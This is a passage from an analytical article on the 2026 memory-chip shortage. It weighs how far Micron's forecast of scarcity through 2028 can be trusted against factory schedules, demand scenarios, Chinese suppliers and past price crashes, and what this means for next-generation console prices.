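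The reported price range for Project Helix is the best evidence that at least one of the consoles will pass $1,000. Its low end, $1,200, is well above van Dreunen's minimum. Barker expects the PS6 to be cheaper to make, though it may still sell for $1,000 or more. Memory is unlikely to explain the whole price difference between the two consoles, since 36 GB of DRAM would cost only $91 more than 30 GB at late-2026 prices. A larger processor and a smaller subsidy could explain more of it.

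The $600 range also suggests that Microsoft hadn't settled the design, the price or both. It may be planning several models, and partners that build their own versions could charge different prices. Van Dreunen said Sharma had acknowledged that the new Xbox would need hardware partners.

### Reports of a delay

In February 2026, Bloomberg cited people familiar with Sony's thinking who said the company was considering moving the PS6 to 2028 or even 2029 because of the memory shortage. Sony had never announced a release date for the console.

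Tao's statement in November that development was on schedule doesn't rule out a 2028 launch. Sony could have moved the launch to that year months before she spoke and still be on schedule for the new date. She was also talking about development, and a company can finish designing a console on time but wait to sell it until parts are cheaper.

The evidence of a delay is stronger for Xbox. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told investors in February that work on the console's chip was on track to support a launch in 2027. In June, iTech Post's *New Xbox Memo Hints at Project Helix Release Targeting Holiday 2027 Window* (2026) interpreted a memo from Sharma as pointing to a launch at the end of 2027. *Fortune*'s report in October then put the launch in the 2028 holiday season.

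*Windows and Xbox teams reportedly clashed over OS experience for gaming* (Bowden, 2026) describes this as the console slipping into 2028. Su's words support that reading, but being ready to support a 2027 launch didn't commit Microsoft to one. In March, TweakTown had already inferred a 2028 release from Microsoft's plan to send out the first development hardware in 2027.

Memory prices may not be the main reason for the later date. Bowden also reports a dispute between Microsoft's Windows and Xbox teams over the operating system, and a console that has to run both Xbox and PC games depends heavily on that software.

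## How far a forecast to 2028 can be trusted

Most of the predictions for shoppers, including a $1,000 console, depend on memory staying scarce for at least two more years. Micron's forecast is the most cited source for this, and the company has extended it twice since December 2025.

### Micron's moving date

| Date | Micron's forecast | Covers at least | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | Tight supply "through and beyond calendar 2026" | To the end of 2026 | 12 months |
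| 24 June 2026 | Tight supply beyond 2027 | To the end of 2027 | 18 months |
| 30 September 2026 | "Much tighter" supply in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 | To the end of 2028 | 27 months |

The earlier forecasts said the shortage would last "beyond" a given date, so the later forecasts don't contradict them. But on its June call, Micron expected the industry's supply to "improve gradually in 2028", and three months later it expected 2028 to be much tighter than 2026. Supply can improve while the market tightens if demand grows faster, but Micron must then have raised its demand estimate considerably over one summer, and it could lower that estimate just as quickly.

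Only the December forecast can be checked so far, and it was right, if anything too cautious. Micron predicted revenue of $18.7 billion for the following quarter. *Micron Blew Past Estimates and Says It Can't See When the Memory* (Ehsan, 2026) gives a full-year total of $133.2 billion, which implies that Micron took in about $23.9 billion that quarter. Even though Micron could see its own orders, its forecast for just three months was off by more than 25%.

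Other forecasters were also too optimistic about supply. Earlier industry forecasts had expected supply and demand to balance in 2028, Swain notes.

Micron hasn't softened its view since September. Scott DeBoer, its chief technology and products officer, told a webinar on 21 October that supply and demand were unlikely to meet in the next two years, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets as HBM Roadmap Runs* (2026). He added, "We actually do not see a time when it comes into balance."

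### What Micron risks by being wrong

Micron has a commercial interest in a gloomy forecast, and US securities law only slightly limits how far the company can exaggerate. The law forbids listed companies from misleading investors about important facts, but gives wide protection to forecasts that come with suitable warnings. Micron opens its results calls with such a warning and adds that it has no obligation to update its forecasts.

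Unlike forecasts, signed contracts are facts, and Micron could face lawsuits and penalties if it misstated the $150 billion of contracted sales or the deposits behind them. Customers' financial commitments, which grew by almost half between June and September, are better evidence for the forecast than Micron executives' statements, because those customers lose money if the shortage ends early.

Consumer companies are looking for long contracts too. Apple was close to a multiyear DRAM deal with Samsung that would start in 2027, according to a Korean newspaper report that EconoTimes summarised in November.

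Micron's spending is weaker evidence for the forecast than its size suggests. Ehsan reports that most of the increase will pay for cleanrooms that open from late 2028. If demand disappoints, a company can put off buying machines and leave a cleanroom half empty, so the spending allows Micron to expand in 2029 but doesn't yet commit it to doing so.

Kota Nosaka, who runs Micron's Japanese subsidiary, said customers were receiving about 50% of the DRAM they asked for, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026). That doesn't mean the world needs twice as much DRAM as it has, because buyers can order more than they need. A PC maker that needs 100 units and expects to receive half of its order has a good reason to ask for 200. It may also place the same order with Samsung and SK Hynix. Once supply improves, buyers cancel the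 extra orders, and the apparent shortage shrinks much faster than real use does.

Take-or-pay contracts discourage phantom orders because buyers have to pay even if they don't take the memory, but these contracts cover only part of the market.

### New factories by date

The dates below are the makers' plans, and the last column shows when they announced or reported them. Some may have moved since.

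| Factory | Product | Milestone | Date of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju, South Korea | DRAM, mainly for HBM | Output rising from 2026 | Late 2025 |
| SK Hynix Yongin, South Korea, first factory | DRAM | First cleanroom opens February 2027 | January 2026 |
| Micron Idaho, first factory | DRAM | First wafers in mid-2027 | December 2025 |
| Micron Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM | Meaningful output from second half of 2027 | January 2026 |
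| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | DRAM, including HBM | Starts operating in 2028 | November 2025 |
| Micron Singapore, new factory | NAND | First wafers in second half of 2028 | January 2026 |
| Micron Hiroshima, Japan, new factory | DRAM | Machines arrive in second half of 2028 | November 2026 |
| Micron Idaho, second factory | DRAM | Operating by end of 2028 | December 2025 |
| Micron New York, first factory | DRAM | First DRAM in 2029 or 2030 | July 2026 and December 2025 |

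Tongluo is quick because Micron bought an existing building from the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip. The New York project is taking much longer. Micron announced it in 2022 and poured the first concrete on 9 July 2026, according to *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산* (박, 2026), which puts the first DRAM production in 2029. In December 2025, Micron itself had given 2030 as the date.

A new factory's first wafers add almost nothing to supply, because engineers install machines in stages and the first chips have more faults than those from an established line. A DRAM wafer spends roughly three months in the factory, and cutting, packaging and testing the chips takes several more weeks. Large customers then test samples from the new site before they accept its chips.

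A factory that started in July 2027 and added capacity for 10,000 wafers a month each quarter would reach 20,000 a month at the end of 2027 and 60,000 at the end of 2028. DRAM makers together process very roughly 2 million wafers a month, so the new factory would add 1% and then 3%. Liang (2026), in *Micron*, reports a September warning from Micron executives that meaningful new supply might not begin to arrive until 2028, and this arithmetic makes that believable.

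Makers can also produce more memory in their existing factories. Micron plans to start volume production on its next DRAM process in the second half of 2027, and expects it to fit about 25% more bits in the same area. Its next generation of NAND is due at the same time and is meant to double density. If density doubled as planned, moving a quarter of Micron's NAND wafers to the new process would raise its total NAND output by 25%. The same move in DRAM would add only about 6%. SSD buyers could therefore see relief before RAM buyers, provided makers don't keep converting NAND space to DRAM.

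The supply side of the forecast is reliable for 2027, because nobody can build a factory from scratch that quickly. It becomes less reliable toward the end of 2028, when several large projects are due close together.

### How much would demand have to slow?

Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by a percentage in the low 20s in both 2027 and 2028, according to EconoTimes. If they grew 22% a year, shipments would be about 49% higher in 2028 than in 2026. The shortage would get worse only if demand grew by more than that.

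Set 2026 supply at 100 and assume that buyers wanted 120. The 120 is a guess, since nobody can observe true demand:

| Yearly growth in demand | Demand in 2028 | Supply in 2028 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 203 | 149 | 27% of demand unmet |
| 22% | 179 | 149 | 17% unmet, as in 2026 |
| 10% | 145 | 149 | Small surplus |

The shortage can end by 2028 even if demand keeps growing, as long as it grows more slowly than about 11% a year. But if buyers wanted 200 in 2026, as a literal reading of Nosaka's 50% would suggest, demand would have to fall by a quarter by 2028. Much of the disagreement about 2028 is over how many of today's orders reflect real demand.

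### If cloud companies spend less on AI

Investors became much less confident about AI in the autumn of 2026. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) listed worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

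A fall in share prices doesn't necessarily mean that orders have fallen, however. In August, before the slide, TrendForce forecast that the large cloud companies' capital spending would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, to about three times its 2025 level. On 1 December, after most of the slide, it still expected DRAM prices to rise in the first half of 2027. It probably wouldn't have forecast this if it had seen the cloud companies cut their 2027 budgets across the board. The cuts it reported were by Chinese cloud companies.

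Demand from cloud companies, the memory industry's most important customers, could shrink even if they didn't cut their budgets. If they spent the same amount on memory in 2027 as in 2026, and prices averaged 30% higher, they would get 23% less memory.

Long contracts would protect Micron's income in that case, but they might not keep memory scarce. A cloud company that has to pay for memory it can't use may try to resell it, if its contract allows, or buy less from other suppliers. Either would leave more chips for other buyers.

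### If AI needs less memory

High prices give AI companies a strong reason to use less memory, and they have started. Since the first half of 2026, cloud companies and server makers have moved some servers from 96 GB and 128 GB memory modules to 32 GB and 64 GB ones, according to TrendForce research that Swain cites. The change could be permanent, but if the servers run badly with less memory, their owners will want to add it back when they can.

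Software could save more. A language model keeps a record of the conversation so far in a key-value cache, which grows with every token (a word or piece of a word). For Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model from Meta, the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, or 33 GB for a 100,000-token conversation. In March 2026, Google publicised TurboQuant, a method that it said shrinks such caches at least sixfold.

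The model itself takes about 141 GB on top of that, which compressing the cache doesn't reduce. So a server handling one long conversation would need 16% less memory, while a busy one handling ten at once would need 58% less.

So far, savings like these haven't reduced total demand. When the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that it could train a strong model cheaply, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, but AI spending then rose sharply. People use AI more when it gets cheaper, and companies put the saved memory towards longer conversations or more agents. This has been the pattern for years, but it isn't guaranteed to continue. A company short of money may buy less memory instead.

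### If makers move wafers back from HBM

TrendForce's forecast for HBM prices points to another weakness in the case for a long shortage. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes. HBM needs at least three times as much silicon per gigabit as ordinary DRAM, so the comparable price is at most $1.00 to $1.83, below the $1.90 average for all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026.

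On those figures, a wafer of HBM would bring in less revenue than a wafer of average DRAM, and HBM also costs more to package. A maker free to choose would switch some wafers back to DDR5. The comparison is rough because the $1.90 average includes HBM. Makers have also promised much of their 2027 output already and want to keep Nvidia as a customer, but they will have more freedom to switch by 2028. Servers would probably get the extra DDR5 before PCs, but it would still ease the shortage for everyone.

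### If Chinese makers fill the gap

CXMT, which makes DRAM, and YMTC, which makes NAND, are the suppliers most likely to help consumers directly, because they sell mostly to customers other than the American data centres that take so much of their rivals' output. EconoTimes reported in November that most of China's planned new memory capacity should be available within two years.

Nikkei Asia reported in February 2026 that the PC makers HP, Dell, Acer and Asus were considering using CXMT's DRAM, which the big Western brands had avoided.

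American rules limit this in two ways. Export controls restrict the machines that Chinese makers can buy for advanced DRAM and NAND, and YMTC has been on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, since December 2022. These rules slow the factories but don't stop Americans from buying drives with YMTC chips. From December 2027, a separate law will bar US government agencies from buying products that contain CXMT or YMTC chips. A PC maker that sells the same laptop to schools, companies and federal offices may find it simpler to keep those chips out of every unit.

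The other limit is CXMT's size. If it makes about a tenth of the world's DRAM, doubling its output by 2028 would add about 10% to the 2026 total. That would help, but it is only about a fifth of the growth Micron expects, and Micron's figure may already include it. CXMT also has Chinese AI companies to supply and no reason to sell below the market price. The unnamed YMTC employee who expected three more years of shortage evidently didn't think Chinese factories would end it sooner.

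Chinese supply could matter more for cheap SSDs and basic RAM kits than for the market as a whole, especially in Asia and Europe.

### If shoppers stop buying

Lower sales of PCs and phones free only a small amount of memory. IDC's forecasts imply that companies will ship about 69 million fewer PCs in 2027 than in 2025, and 353 million fewer phones costing less than $200. If each PC has 16 GB and each phone has 4 GB, the drop would free 2.5 billion GB of DRAM a year, or about 5% of the industry's output at its late-2026 rate. At current growth rates, the industry adds that much output in about three months.

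Even the 5% is too high, because some people who can't find a $150 phone will buy a better one with more memory. Much of the decline also happened in 2026, and DRAM prices kept rising anyway.

Businesses could also buy less. Neil Shah of Counterpoint told Swain that companies would have to be careful about which equipment to upgrade and which to "stretch". But a collapse in consumer demand would not be enough to end the shortage unless AI orders also weakened.

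### The last two booms

Memory has gone from shortage to glut many times. The table uses TrendForce's contract prices for an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, the standard PC memory chip of the period:

| | 2018–2019 | 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price | $8.19 (September 2018) | $4.10 (July–September 2021) |
| Lowest price | $2.81 (late 2019) | $1.30 (September 2023) |
| Fall | 66% | 68% |
| Micron's quarterly revenue, peak to low | $8.4 billion to $4.8 billion | $8.6 billion to $3.7 billion |

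The earlier fall was fast, reaching 44% in six months. Large cloud companies had bought more memory than they needed and stopped ordering while they used it up. Micron now depends on this kind of customer much more than it did then.

Micron didn't foresee either fall early enough to be useful. In September 2018, it forecast revenue of about $8.1 billion for the next quarter. Three months later, it forecast only $6 billion for the following quarter. In spring 2022 it was reporting strong demand, but on 30 June it forecast revenue of $7.2 billion for a quarter in which analysts had expected about $9 billion. Its revenue that quarter was $6.6 billion. That September it cut its planned spending on factory machines by nearly half, so a half-built cleanroom is poor evidence of future supply.

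Independent analysts sometimes did better. Gartner predicted in January 2018 that NAND prices would weaken that year and DRAM prices in 2019. It was right about the order and roughly right about the timing, but it expected growing Chinese production to cause the fall, which had little to do with it. Morgan Stanley warned of a downturn in August 2021, just as DRAM contract prices peaked. In September 2024 it forecast an oversupply of HBM in 2025, but the shortage came instead.

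The current boom differs from the one in 2018 in three ways. Customers could cancel most of their orders then, but now many would have to pay for the chips anyway. HBM uses wafers that would once have produced a glut of PC memory. Makers also entered this boom after two years of low investment, with little spare cleanroom space.

Prices also have much more room to fall than they did in 2018. Micron's gross margin was about 61% at its peak that year and 87% in the summer of 2026. At 87%, memory that sells for $100 costs $13 to make. If the price dropped by two-thirds, to $33, a fall as large as the last two, Micron's margin would still be about 61%. Makers would therefore have no immediate reason to close production lines to prop up prices.

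### Who expects an earlier end

Samsung and SK Hynix broadly share Micron's view, and none of the three has publicly named a date for the shortage to end.

TrendForce is the most important dissenter, because it expects DRAM prices to start falling in early 2028 in its main forecast. This is hard to reconcile with Micron's claim that the market will be much tighter throughout 2028 than in 2026. Falling prices wouldn't necessarily mean a glut, though, since prices can fall a long way from a record before supply exceeds demand.

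TrendForce sells its research to both buyers and sellers of memory, so it has less to gain from predicting scarcity than Micron does. But its forecast missed by a wide margin at the end of 2025, so its record isn't good enough to settle the question. Both forecasts expect memory to stay expensive in 2027, and the factory opening dates support them. Micron's forecast for 2028 depends on AI orders that customers could still reduce, and new factories could open in time to meet those orders.
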